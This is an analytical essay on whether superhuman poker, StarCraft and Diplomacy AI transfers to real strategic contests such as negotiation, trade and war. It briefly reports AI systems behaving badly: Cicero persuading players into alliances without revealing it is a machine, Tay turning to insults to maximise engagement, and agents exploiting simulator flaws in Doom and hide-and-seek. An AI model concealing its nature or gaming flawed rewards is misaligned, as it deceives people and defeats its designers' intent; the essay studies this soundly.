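# What superhuman strategic game AI implies for real-world strategic capability and risk

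## What the game-playing systems achieved, and what "transfer" can mean

Strategic capability is the ability to get good outcomes when they depend on what other agents choose to do. Negotiators, generals, poker players and firms setting prices all need it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long studied it through games, because games have fixed rules, a clear score and human experts to measure a program against. Programs overtook the best humans at checkers, then at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016, all games in which both players see the whole board. Between 2017 and 2022, four systems matched or beat strong human players at games with bluffing, hidden information or bargaining: Libratus at two-player poker, Pluribus at six-player poker, AlphaStar at the video game StarCraft II, and Cicero at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them.

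People also bluff, plan and bargain in business, diplomacy and war, so these four results often come up when someone asks how good AI might become at those activities. How much they prove depends on what carries over from the games to the real world.

### Some terms, with rock-paper-scissors

Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning that players do not see everything relevant, such as each other's cards. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is also zero-sum, and it has imperfect information because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. It is small enough to work through.

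Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, scoring +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Ann plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Bob's best reply is to play paper every round. He then wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so he gains an average of a quarter of a point per round. This is the exploitability of Ann's strategy, the average amount it loses to an opponent who responds perfectly. If Ann instead plays each option a third of the time, Bob can't average more than zero. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

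In a two-player zero-sum game that favours neither side, a player at equilibrium cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, point out that in rock-paper-scissors this player cannot win on average either. In poker, the equilibrium player can win on average because opponents make mistakes that cost them money. Equilibrium play in poker also includes bluffing. Opponents learn to fold against a player who bets only with strong cards and to call one who bluffs constantly, so good play mixes strong bets and bluffs at the right frequencies.

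Game programs usually look for such strategies by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. Naive self-play can go in circles. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of a program that favours rock being replaced by one that favours paper, then one that favours scissors, then one that favours rock again. The poker programs avoid this with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the program works out how much more or less each action it passed over would have earned, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its "regret". It then plays actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has played approaches a Nash equilibrium.

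That guarantee doesn't hold in games with more than two players or in mixed-motive games, where interests partly conflict and partly coincide. With three or more players, each can compute an equilibrium and play their part in it, but the combined strategies may not form an equilibrium because the players picked different ones. In mixed-motive games, players also need to find partners. In Diplomacy, for example, an attack often needs the support of a neighbour's army, so two players can gain together at the expense of a third, until one of them decides the army is more useful elsewhere.

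### How strong each system was

| System | Game | Human opponents | Result | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Four professionals who specialise in this game | Beat all four over 120,000 hands | Self-play without human games |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 13 professionals, five at a time; two others, each against five copies | Won overall in both formats, 10,000 hands each | Self-play without human games |
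| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, one against one | Players on the game's public server | Grandmaster rank, above 99.8% of ranked players | Imitation of human games, then self-play in a "league" |
| Cicero (2022) | Diplomacy with written negotiation | 82 people in an online league | Top 10% of participants with more than one game | Human games and messages, plus self-play kept close to human play |

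Libratus produced the cleanest of these results. No-limit Texas hold'em lets a player bet any amount up to everything they have, which gives even the two-player game about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how Libratus handled this in three steps. It first solved a simplified game, with similar hands and bet sizes grouped together, to get a rough "blueprint". During play, it computed a finer strategy for the situation it had actually reached. Overnight, it worked out replies to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that the blueprint lacked. The match lasted 20 days in January 2017, with $200,000 in prize money to motivate the human players. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand, a margin that luck would produce about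 twice in 10,000 such matches if the hands were independent. The professionals had nearly three weeks to find a weakness they could exploit and didn't, so "superhuman" seems a fair description.

Pluribus extended the approach to six-player poker, where there is no theoretical guarantee that it will work. Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat elite humans consistently rather than to find a particular equilibrium. All their opponents had won more than $1 million at poker. Two of them, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played against five copies of the program. Elias holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and Ferguson has won six World Series of Poker events. Brown told Scientific American, in *Humans Fold*, that he would call the result "a superhuman performance". The win rate was high for this form of poker, though noisy. Computing the blueprint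 took eight days on one 64-core server, which the developers estimated would cost about $144 to rent.

AlphaStar's results need more careful wording. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only what their own units can see. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, which put it above 84% of humans. They then trained it for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. The final version played 30 games with each of the game's three "races" (factions with different units), under anonymous accounts, and placed above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

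That is Grandmaster level, the highest of seven tiers, but up to 180 people could still rank above it. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, had a rating of about 6,336, higher than AlphaStar's with any of the three races (6,275, 6,048 and 5,835). Wünsch wrote that its control "doesn't feel superhuman", and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, told DeepMind that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". An earlier version had beaten both players 10–0 in December 2018, but it played only one race on one map, without the restricted camera view that humans have and with looser limits on how often it could act. Wünsch was also not playing his usual race, and a prototype that did use the camera lost a follow-up game to Komincz.

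The online games also did not test whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to beat it, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm noted that humans had learned, with experience, to beat the AI systems of the day in StarCraft II and in Dota 2, a team battle game. They suggested that the training methods behind those systems, unlike the ones for two-player poker, were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

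Cicero played Diplomacy, the only one of the four games in which words matter. A language model writes its messages, and a planner chooses its moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports on 40 games that Cicero played on a public website. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents; an even split among seven players would be about 14.3%. It came second among the 19 participants who played five or more games, and first in a tournament of 21 participants. The researchers call this "strong human-level performance", and the results don't support a stronger claim. Each turn allowed five minutes of negotiation, and the researchers suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero's occasional blunders pass as human ones. The site told users in general terms that AI research took place there, but nobody told the players that they faced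 a machine in these games, and no message during play showed that anyone believed they did.

### What the developers expected

The developers presented their techniques as useful beyond games. Brown and Sandholm opened their account of Libratus by listing business strategy, negotiation, strategic pricing, finance, cybersecurity and military applications as real situations that involve hidden information, and closed it by describing their techniques as "largely domain independent" and so applicable outside recreation. After Pluribus, Sandholm said in Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* that beating five players at once opened the way to "a wide variety of real-world problems". Brown, quoted in Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, mentioned "everything from cybersecurity to combating fraud", along with self-driving cars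 in traffic.

Sandholm had a commercial stake in being right. He founded Strategic Machine, which took an exclusive licence to the Libratus technology for use in "many different applications", according to Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed*. The Pluribus paper declares that both authors had an interest in Strategic Machine and in a second company, Strategy Robot. These interests don't make their claims wrong.

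DeepMind expected that the AlphaStar methods "could be applied to many other domains", and the accompanying paper names personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics. The Cicero team wanted to build agents that can "plan, coordinate, and negotiate with humans in natural language". They were more cautious about Cicero itself, describing Diplomacy as a testbed with many open problems, and they listed misuse of goal-driven dialogue among their ethical concerns.

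### Four claims in one word

Transfer means that a skill or method gained in one setting works in another that it was not built for. Someone who says that poker AI "transfers" to negotiation could be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

They could mean that the trained system itself would work elsewhere. Nobody showed this for any of the four, and it is hardly plausible. Libratus learned only probabilities for actions in poker. Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up*, a contemporary account, said that Libratus would be "out of its depth" even at a poker table with more players, and Pluribus did need a new way of searching ahead for that. When StarCraft's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test, the team did not retrain the system and tested it only on the four maps it had trained on. Cicero's planner handles only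 orders to armies and fleets, so it cannot represent a wage claim or a ceasefire.

The developers mostly meant that their method would transfer, so that a new system built the same way for a new problem would also do well. This is far more credible, and the poker work supports it, since a recognisable version of the Libratus method won at six-player poker two years later. But the method also relies on data or knowledge specific to the game. Vinyals and colleagues say that their imitation step works only where a large stock of human demonstrations exists, and that choosing which features of human strategy to preserve took knowledge of StarCraft. Libratus learned from no human games, but it still took most of its bet sizes from those that earlier poker programs commonly used.

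A method can also fail to transfer between versions of the same game. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did badly in games with several humans, even without conversation. It had learned to play in ways that potential human allies did not expect. The researchers think self-play may have been enough for six-player poker because poker gives players so few chances to cooperate. If they are right, Pluribus's success at six-player poker is weaker evidence about handling alliances than the number of players suggests.

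A third possibility is that training a general AI system on games might make it a better strategist in general. Such systems handle many kinds of task and today usually have a language model at their core. None of the four results bears on this possibility, because none of the four systems is general. Cicero's developers took a language model trained on internet text and specialised it on nearly 13 million messages from Diplomacy games. Testing the idea would require training a general system on games and measuring its performance on something other than a game before and after the training.

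The claim may also be only about what is possible for machines. In that case the result serves as a counterexample, and no ability has to transfer from the game to the world. Libratus bluffed successfully and beat four specialists at two-player poker without having studied any human games beforehand. This showed that high-level bluffing in that game does not require a feel for people, which a reasonable person could have believed before 2017. Cicero likewise showed that a machine can talk strangers into an alliance without giving itself away. This is the best supported of the four claims because the match demonstrates it directly, but it holds only for the conditions of the match. Someone can accept Cicero's results in forty fast games of Diplomacy and still doubt that a machine could negotiate a trade treaty, where the talks last for years and the parties can dispute the rules themselves.

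## What games supply that real contests do not

The rules of Diplomacy fix who is playing, what an army can do and how the result is scored, so Cicero's developers did not have to decide these things. Game theorists describe a game by listing its players, the actions open to each of them, what each one observes, how actions change the state of the game, the payoffs, and the conditions under which play ends. Once all of these are specified, a program can practise against itself. In a war or a trade dispute, any of them can change, or become a matter of argument, during the contest.

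| Part of a game | Six-player poker | The First World War | A trade dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Six, fixed for the hand | Italy joined in 1915 and the United States in 1917; Russia left in 1918 | Two governments at first, then perhaps courts, exporters and other countries |
| Actions | Fold, call or raise | Armies introduced poison gas and tanks | Tariffs, but also export bans, slow customs checks or a concession on something unrelated |
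| Observations | Own cards, shared cards and every bet | Reports from scouts, prisoners and newspapers, some of them false | Public statements, and guesses about what the other side would accept |
| Effects of actions | Fixed by the rules and a shuffled deck | Nobody could look up the result of an offensive | Firms may reroute goods, raise prices or absorb the cost |
| Payoffs | Chips won or lost | Disputed within each country, and revised as the war went on | Steelmakers and carmakers in one country may want opposite results |
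| End | One player remains, or the players show their cards | An armistice in 1918, then years of argument over reparations | A deal that either side may reopen |

Even the hidden information in poker comes from a known list, since two cards from a 52-card deck can make only 1,326 different hands. As Brown and Sandholm explain, Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand, works out how it would act with every one of them, and only then plays the hand it holds. A government guessing what another will accept in trade talks has no such list. It may not know, or have thought to ask, that the other side's coalition partner has threatened to quit over fishing quotas.

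Poker also limits how surprising an action can be. The rules allow any whole-dollar bet between $100 and $10,000, and Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 sizes at each decision. If an opponent bets $150 when the program has prepared only for $100 and $200, it usually computes a reply on the spot, though early in a hand it may treat the bet as one of those sizes. Both methods work because $150 falls within a known range and the rules fix the bet's effect on the pot. When German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, the defenders had no similar attack to base a response on.

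Defining a payoff is hard for machine learning even in civilian tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and played to maximise its score. A self-driving car should deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life in uncertain situations, and somebody has to turn all those aims into a number. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily. "Games are a very, very unusual thing", he said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). His example of a badly chosen score was that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose goal was to engage people on Twitter. By his account, racist insults turned out to work best, and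 Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.

The same article described StarCraft II as a game that AI still could not beat, but AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank the following year. Predictions about which game AI will take longest to master have tended to be wrong. Domingos's remark was about what games leave out, so another win at a game doesn't refute it. A trade negotiator whose country contains both steelmakers and carmakers cannot maximise anything until someone decides whose losses count for more. The two governments' gains and losses also don't usually add up to zero, and a war can leave both sides worse off than if neither had fought. Facebook AI (2019), which built Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, notes that two-player zero-sum contests are common in recreational games but very rare in real life.

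### Small worlds and large worlds

In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage worried about a similar gap in his own theory of rational choice, now called Bayesian decision theory. In this theory, a person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and chooses the action with the best expected result. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates it with a cook making an omelette. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With three acts and two possible states of the egg, there are six consequences to compare.

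If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the two states become four. If the cook would have to decide what to eat instead of a spoiled omelette, the cook can replace "break it into the bowl" with a longer plan, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong. With enough additions, a whole chain of decisions becomes a single choice of plan, made in advance. A poker program's blueprint is such a plan, with an instruction for every situation that can arise in its simplified version of the game.

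Savage summed up the approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the first proverb to a whole life, because nobody could list every policy and every state of the world. People instead confine their attention to a small world, a problem narrow enough for them to look before they leap. The economist Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, describes a large world as one with some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them.

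Savage's and Binmore's remarks about games are compatible because they concern different obstacles. Savage wrote that planning even a game of chess by his principle is beyond human power. A complete list of chess positions exists in principle, but it is far too long for a person to go through. Fast computers and good shortcuts get around that obstacle, as Libratus did with its 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls a game a small world "almost by definition", because the obstacle he has in mind is that nobody can write a complete list for a large world.

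More computing power helps much less when the relevant possibilities have not been thought of. Binmore grants that economists would have done better over the credit crunch of 2007–2008 if they had tried harder, but he points out that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for not considering that velocities near the speed of light might not add in the ordinary way. Newton lacked the idea, and calculating faster with the ideas he had would not have supplied it.

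Someone also has to choose the small world. Savage could give no general rule for this and suspected that it came down to judgement and experience. In a game, the rules define it. Before any calculation can begin, a trade minister has to decide whether the dispute is about tariffs alone, or also about a military alliance and next year's election. None of the four game systems had to make a choice like that, so their victories don't show how well they would make it.

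Game methods can still apply to parts of real life, because large worlds contain small ones. A fishing-licence auction with published rules is close to a game, even during a bitter trade dispute. Binmore keeps Bayesian decision theory as a modelling tool and objects only to the claim that it is the one rational way to make every decision.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Even complete rules are not enough if a system practises in one setting and performs in another. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it. It calls an environment kind if the two match closely, which it considers necessary for accurate inference, and wicked if they don't. The paper is about people, but a trained program also learns in one setting and acts in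 another.

Poker lets a program practise under much the same conditions as a real match. Libratus trained with the same deck, betting rules and scoring that it met in its match. Diplomacy's rules are just as complete, but practice is less realistic there, because playing against copies of itself did not prepare a program for human allies.

Hogarth and his colleagues open with a story about an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, but he was spreading it with his hands as he went from one patient to the next, so his predictions kept coming true. He got plenty of feedback, and all of it confirmed his mistake. A government can end up in the same position if it arms because it expects a neighbour to attack, and the neighbour arms in reply.

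Kahneman and Klein, who come from rival schools of psychology, agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn it. They count both poker and warfare as predictable enough despite their uncertainty, because good moves still reliably improve the odds. If they are right, a machine could in principle learn to be good at war, but real wars offer much less opportunity to learn. Pluribus could review its choices after every simulated hand, whereas a general fights a handful of campaigns, historians argue for decades about why each one went as it did, and the weapons change in between. A faithful simulator could make up the difference if someone knew how to build one.

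### What 10,000 hands do for the better player

Real contests are also rare, and the Pluribus match shows how much that matters, at least in poker. Playing against five professionals at a time, the program won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves an average, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. Multiplying 25 thousandths by 100, the square root of 10,000, gives a spread of 2.5 big blinds for a single hand, so luck moves the result of one hand about fifty times as far as skill does.

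After *n* hands, the better player's expected lead is 0.048 × *n* big blinds, while the spread around it is only 2.5 × √*n*. The lead grows faster than the spread, so skill shows up eventually. If the totals follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the chance that the better player is ahead looks like this:

| Hands played | Expected lead, in big blinds | Better player ahead, luck partly removed | Better player ahead, raw results |
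|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 58% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 73% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 480 | 97% | 73% |

The third column understates the effect of luck, because the researchers had already removed much of it. Their method estimates the average value of each situation and adjusts the winnings, so if the program gets a very strong hand, some of what it wins with that hand does not count. According to Facebook AI, this cut the number of hands they needed by a factor of about ten. The raw spread must therefore be about √10 times larger, or 7.9 big blinds per hand, which gives the last column. On raw results, the better player is still behind after 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time. Facebook AI similarly reports that top professionals commonly lose money over that many hands through bad luck.

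The 48 thousandths is itself an estimate. If the true margin were half as large, the 97% would fall to about 83%. It can be hard to tell which of two strong players is better. After Brown and Sandholm had finished their paper, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. He lost 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 10 thousandths, so the result was too close to show which of them was better.

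A game can be played 10,000 times, but a war cannot be repeated to see which side has the better strategist. How much a single result reveals about skill depends on the contest. The better poker player wins only slightly more than half of single hands, so one hand shows almost nothing about who is better, while one game of chess between a master and a beginner is usually enough. A war probably reveals more than a single poker hand because it contains thousands of decisions.

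But luck averages out only if the decisions are fairly independent, which the organisers of the poker match ensured by resetting every player to 10,000 chips at the start of each hand. A general who loses an army does not get it back for the next battle, so early bad luck can decide a campaign before better judgement can make a difference. Observers of a real crisis can't correct for luck afterwards either, because nobody knows what each position was worth on average.

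Repetition also rewards some skills more than others. Darren Elias thought the program's greatest strength was mixing its actions truly at random, which he said most people can't do. Over thousands of hands, opponents can notice and exploit a mixture that is slightly wrong. In a one-time confrontation, they can't observe how often each action is chosen, so getting the mixture exactly right is worth much less.

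### Whether open rules favour the stronger side

The differences so far suggest that games make a machine look more capable than it would be in a real contest, but one could argue that fixed rules have the opposite effect. A poker player, however good, can only fold, call or raise. Outside the game, a more capable side might find a move that nobody had listed, bring a bystander into the contest or change what the contest is about. On this view, fixed rules protect the weaker side, and a machine that wins under them would have an even larger advantage in a contest without them.

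The poker results give this argument some support. Professionals generally regard "donk betting" (opening a round of betting after ending the previous round with a call) as a mistake, but Pluribus does it far more often than they do. Michael Gagliano, who played against the program, told Facebook AI that it made several plays that humans simply do not make, especially in bet sizing. Hold'em has simple rules and a lot of money at stake, yet its best players had still overlooked legal options. Trade lawyers and staff officers have fewer cases to learn from and more options to consider, so they have probably overlooked options in their own fields.

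Pluribus, however, could learn that its unusual bets were profitable by playing them repeatedly under the correct rules. A really new action has no such record, so its inventor knows less about its effects than about those of an ordinary move, and that can cancel the advantage of novelty. The chlorine at Ypres opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the German command had not expected so much success and had few reserves ready to exploit it. Five months later at Loos, when both sides had masks, the British released gas of their own, and in places the wind blew it back over British trenches.

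The weaker side can also invent new options, and often has more reason to. A government losing a tariff war can look for allies, go to court or drag out the talks until the other side faces an election. A losing poker player's only comparable option is to leave the table.

Open rules should favour a side that is better at inventing actions and at finding out, using few resources, whether they work. The advantage should last until the other side copies or counters those actions. I think the argument needs this narrower claim rather than "the more capable side wins by more".

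Binmore's account of large worlds fits this version. He expects people to think hardest about the events they consider likely, and to think again when something unexpected happens. A side that can rethink quickly should therefore gain from surprises.

Victories at games are weak evidence that a system has these abilities, because the rules specified every action it could take and it could test those actions in practice games. A better test would keep the players the same and vary how much the rules leave open, which neither the poker nor the StarCraft matches did. Until someone runs such a test, the argument from open rules has to rest on evidence of invention outside games.

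### Where games overstate capability and where they understate it

A system looks more capable in a game than it would be in a trade war because the game provides a list of possible actions, an agreed score, practice that matches the test and thousands of repetitions. Games also usually give players equal starting positions. Poker players, for example, begin with the same number of chips, so skill and luck decide the result. Real rivals begin with unequal armies and markets, and the larger one can often make worse decisions and still win. Arguments from chess played at odds are about how much of a handicap skill can overcome. Human players may also be a lower standard than they seem. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, warned in Quanta Magazine against overestimating AI victories over them because "humans are not very good at games".

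Other differences work in the opposite direction, because games also impose limits that real contests may not. In the poker Pluribus played, no player could lose more than 100 big blinds in a hand, which limited the reward for even a brilliant decision. AlphaStar's view and rate of action were restricted, but an attacker on a computer network would have no reason to accept such limits. Pluribus played only one seat at a time in its main match, but it needed just two processors and played about twice as fast as professionals do, so an organisation could run many copies of it.

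Some real contests are small and frequent enough to supply the repetition that a foreign minister lacks. A company that bargains with 10,000 suppliers could turn a margin too small to notice in one negotiation into a reliable profit. Fraud prevention, one of the uses Brown suggested for the poker methods, also offers repetition. Fraudsters change their methods, so the list of actions never stays complete for long, but a bank sees many attempted frauds and often learns within weeks which ones it missed.

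## Whether self-play can work without a faithful simulator

A hospital that bargains with its nurses once a year gives a program far fewer real cases to learn from than a bank's fraud department does. Training a system for such rare contests the way Libratus trained for poker would require a simulator, a program that returns the consequences of any action, and nobody has one that models people faithfully. Developers can instead learn a model of the world from data, train in a rough simulator and then correct for its differences from reality, or let the system practise in the real world. Learned models and rough simulators have produced clear successes, mostly on problems where physics matters more than other people's choices.

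### What the self-play loop needs

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. In each round, copies of the system play a game, the simulator scores the result, the training program updates the system to make successful actions more likely, and the simulator resets everything for the next game. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two commands that most software for such training has. "Reset" returns a starting position, and "step" takes an action and returns what happens next, the reward, and whether the game is over.

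Suppose a developer has two copies of a system bargain over nurses' pay, one for the hospital and one for the union. If the hospital copy refuses to improve its offer, the simulator has to predict correctly how the nurses would respond, such as by striking or by grudgingly accepting. The score also has to be reliable. If it counts only this year's wage bill, the hospital copy will learn to hold pay down until half the staff leave. The system needs many repetitions to learn from, because luck hides small differences in skill, as it did in the poker matches. Each repetition also needs an easy and complete reset, which isn't possible with real nurses because they remember last year's broken promise.

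A language model could fill these gaps with guesses. Liu and colleagues partly do this by having a language model write its own practice environments as code. But they warn that self-play without outside information tends to amplify a model's errors, so they base the environments on documents from a large text collection. If a model's training leads it to predict that strikes collapse within a week, and the same model runs both negotiators and the simulated nurses, no amount of practice will expose the mistake.

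### Learning a model of the world

DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), showed that a program can plan without being given a game's rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the actual rules of Go to look ahead, while MuZero learns a substitute. A neural network turns the current position into a set of numbers and produces a new set for each imagined move. From these numbers, it predicts which moves are promising, who will win, and any points scored along the way. It doesn't have to predict what the board will look like, so it can ignore details that don't affect the result.

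In Go, planning with MuZero's learned model worked as well as planning with a perfect model, even at 10 seconds per move instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. In 57 Atari video games, extra planning helped much less, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulated continuations per decision. MuZero's developers suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari.

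MuZero still needed a simulator to practise in. It played complete games of Go against itself, and the game program determined who had won. Its main Atari version used 20 billion frames of play. At the original console's 60 frames per second, that is more than ten years of continuous play, but training took 12 hours. A version limited to 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, reached a median of seven times a human tester's score, compared with twenty times for the main version. The method also leaves out chance and hidden information, which both matter in bargaining. Its model predicts a single next state for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

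The Dreamer programs go further and train inside the learned model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the latest, Dreamer 4, which used 2,541 hours of recorded play in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building. The program learned to predict each video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then practised in its own predicted video, without interacting with the game.

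Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Tested in the real game, Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of 1,000 attempts of an hour each, guided by a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks. The rate is low, but no earlier agent had found one after learning from recordings alone. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, which a player needs before mining diamonds, in 29% of attempts, compared with 11% for a large pretrained model that only imitated the recordings.

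The learned version of Minecraft works well over short stretches. A human player who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, could complete 14. The best earlier model allowed the player to complete only five, and it tended to fill the scene with large structures the player never built. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, generates a much wider variety of worlds to explore, but it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Hafner and colleagues say that models of this kind still struggle to simulate the exact physics of objects. None of these tests included a rival who was making their own plans.

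### How errors add up, and how planners find them

Suppose a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it predicts every step correctly is about 90% for a 10-step plan (0.99<sup>10</sup>) and about 37% for a 100-step plan.

| Right at each step | Right throughout 10 steps | Right throughout 100 steps | Right throughout 1,000 steps |
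|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If errors are independent, making them ten times rarer allows plans about ten times as long. Independence is a simplification, so this estimate can be too high or too low. One bad prediction can lead to a situation unlike anything in the training data, where the next prediction is worse. But many errors are harmless. For example, a model of a pay negotiation can get the colour of the meeting room wrong.

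Planners can limit the errors caused by an inaccurate model by often starting again from real events. MuZero makes a new plan after every real move, and Dreamer 4 starts each imagined sequence from a recorded moment. A human or machine negotiator can likewise reconsider after each reply. This helps less when a decision is hard to reverse, such as calling a strike or firing a missile.

A worse problem is that a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which favours plans the model overrates as well as good ones. Suppose 100 pay offers are equally good for the hospital, and the errors in the model's estimates of their value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £10,000. The offer that looks best will, on average, look about £25,000 better than it is. Searching 10,000 such offers raises the exaggeration to about £39,000 without finding a better one.

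In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The program found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,090 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. Making the model's predictions more random made the trick unreliable. The program's survival time then fell to about 920 steps in the model and rose to about 1,090 in the real game.

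Hand-written simulators have errors too, and self-play is good at finding them. In 2019, OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls. The designers had not known that their simulated physics allowed this. The error was harmless in hide-and-seek, but a military planner that relied on a similar one would lose real troops.

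### Simulation first, then adjustment

Engineers can reduce such errors by comparing the simulator with reality, correcting it, and training again. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this with Swift, a small racing drone that steers by its own camera (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Swift learned to fly in a simulator in under an hour on one workstation. The researchers then flew the real drone, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator, and continued training. Swift went on to win 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time.

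The fix worked because the simulator was already nearly right and the remaining errors were easy to measure. Air behaves much the same on every flight, and a drone can fly the course again a few minutes later. Swift also did not need to predict its opponents. It did not register whether it was ahead or behind, so it always flew as fast as it could. The human pilots could take fewer risks when they led. The race is therefore strong evidence that motor skills can transfer from simulation, but it provides little evidence about strategy.

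Dogfights do have an opponent who reacts. In August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, in a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA. The program received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to estimate from imperfect sensors. DARPA then moved AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 one of them flew against a human in a real F-16. DARPA says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce who won.

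This is the best example so far of adversarial skill carrying over from simulation to the real world, but without a score, nobody outside the programme can tell how much of the 5–0 advantage carried over. It is also a favourable case, because two aircraft within sight of each other have known flight limits, the goal is clear, and the enemy can't call in an ally or offer a ceasefire.

### Practice in the real world

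*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that AI systems should learn mainly from their own actions in the world. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that game-playing systems never advanced from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Language models gained breadth by learning from human text, but Silver and Sutton think this limits the models to what humans already know.

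The systems they propose would learn over months or years instead of within short conversations. Their rewards would come from measurements such as exam results, heart rate or profit, rather than a person's judgement of whether an action looks sensible. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would help correct that choice. Each system would also keep a model of the world and revise it when predictions failed. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed give a general reason for such revision, which they call the "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation needs continual updating.

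Silver and Sutton's main example of a system that already learns this way is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs, generated another 100 million, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof practised with a proof checker, which is about as faithful as a simulator can be because its verdicts are always right. It also takes almost no effort to reset. AlphaProof is therefore poor evidence that a system could learn to settle pay disputes by taking part in them.

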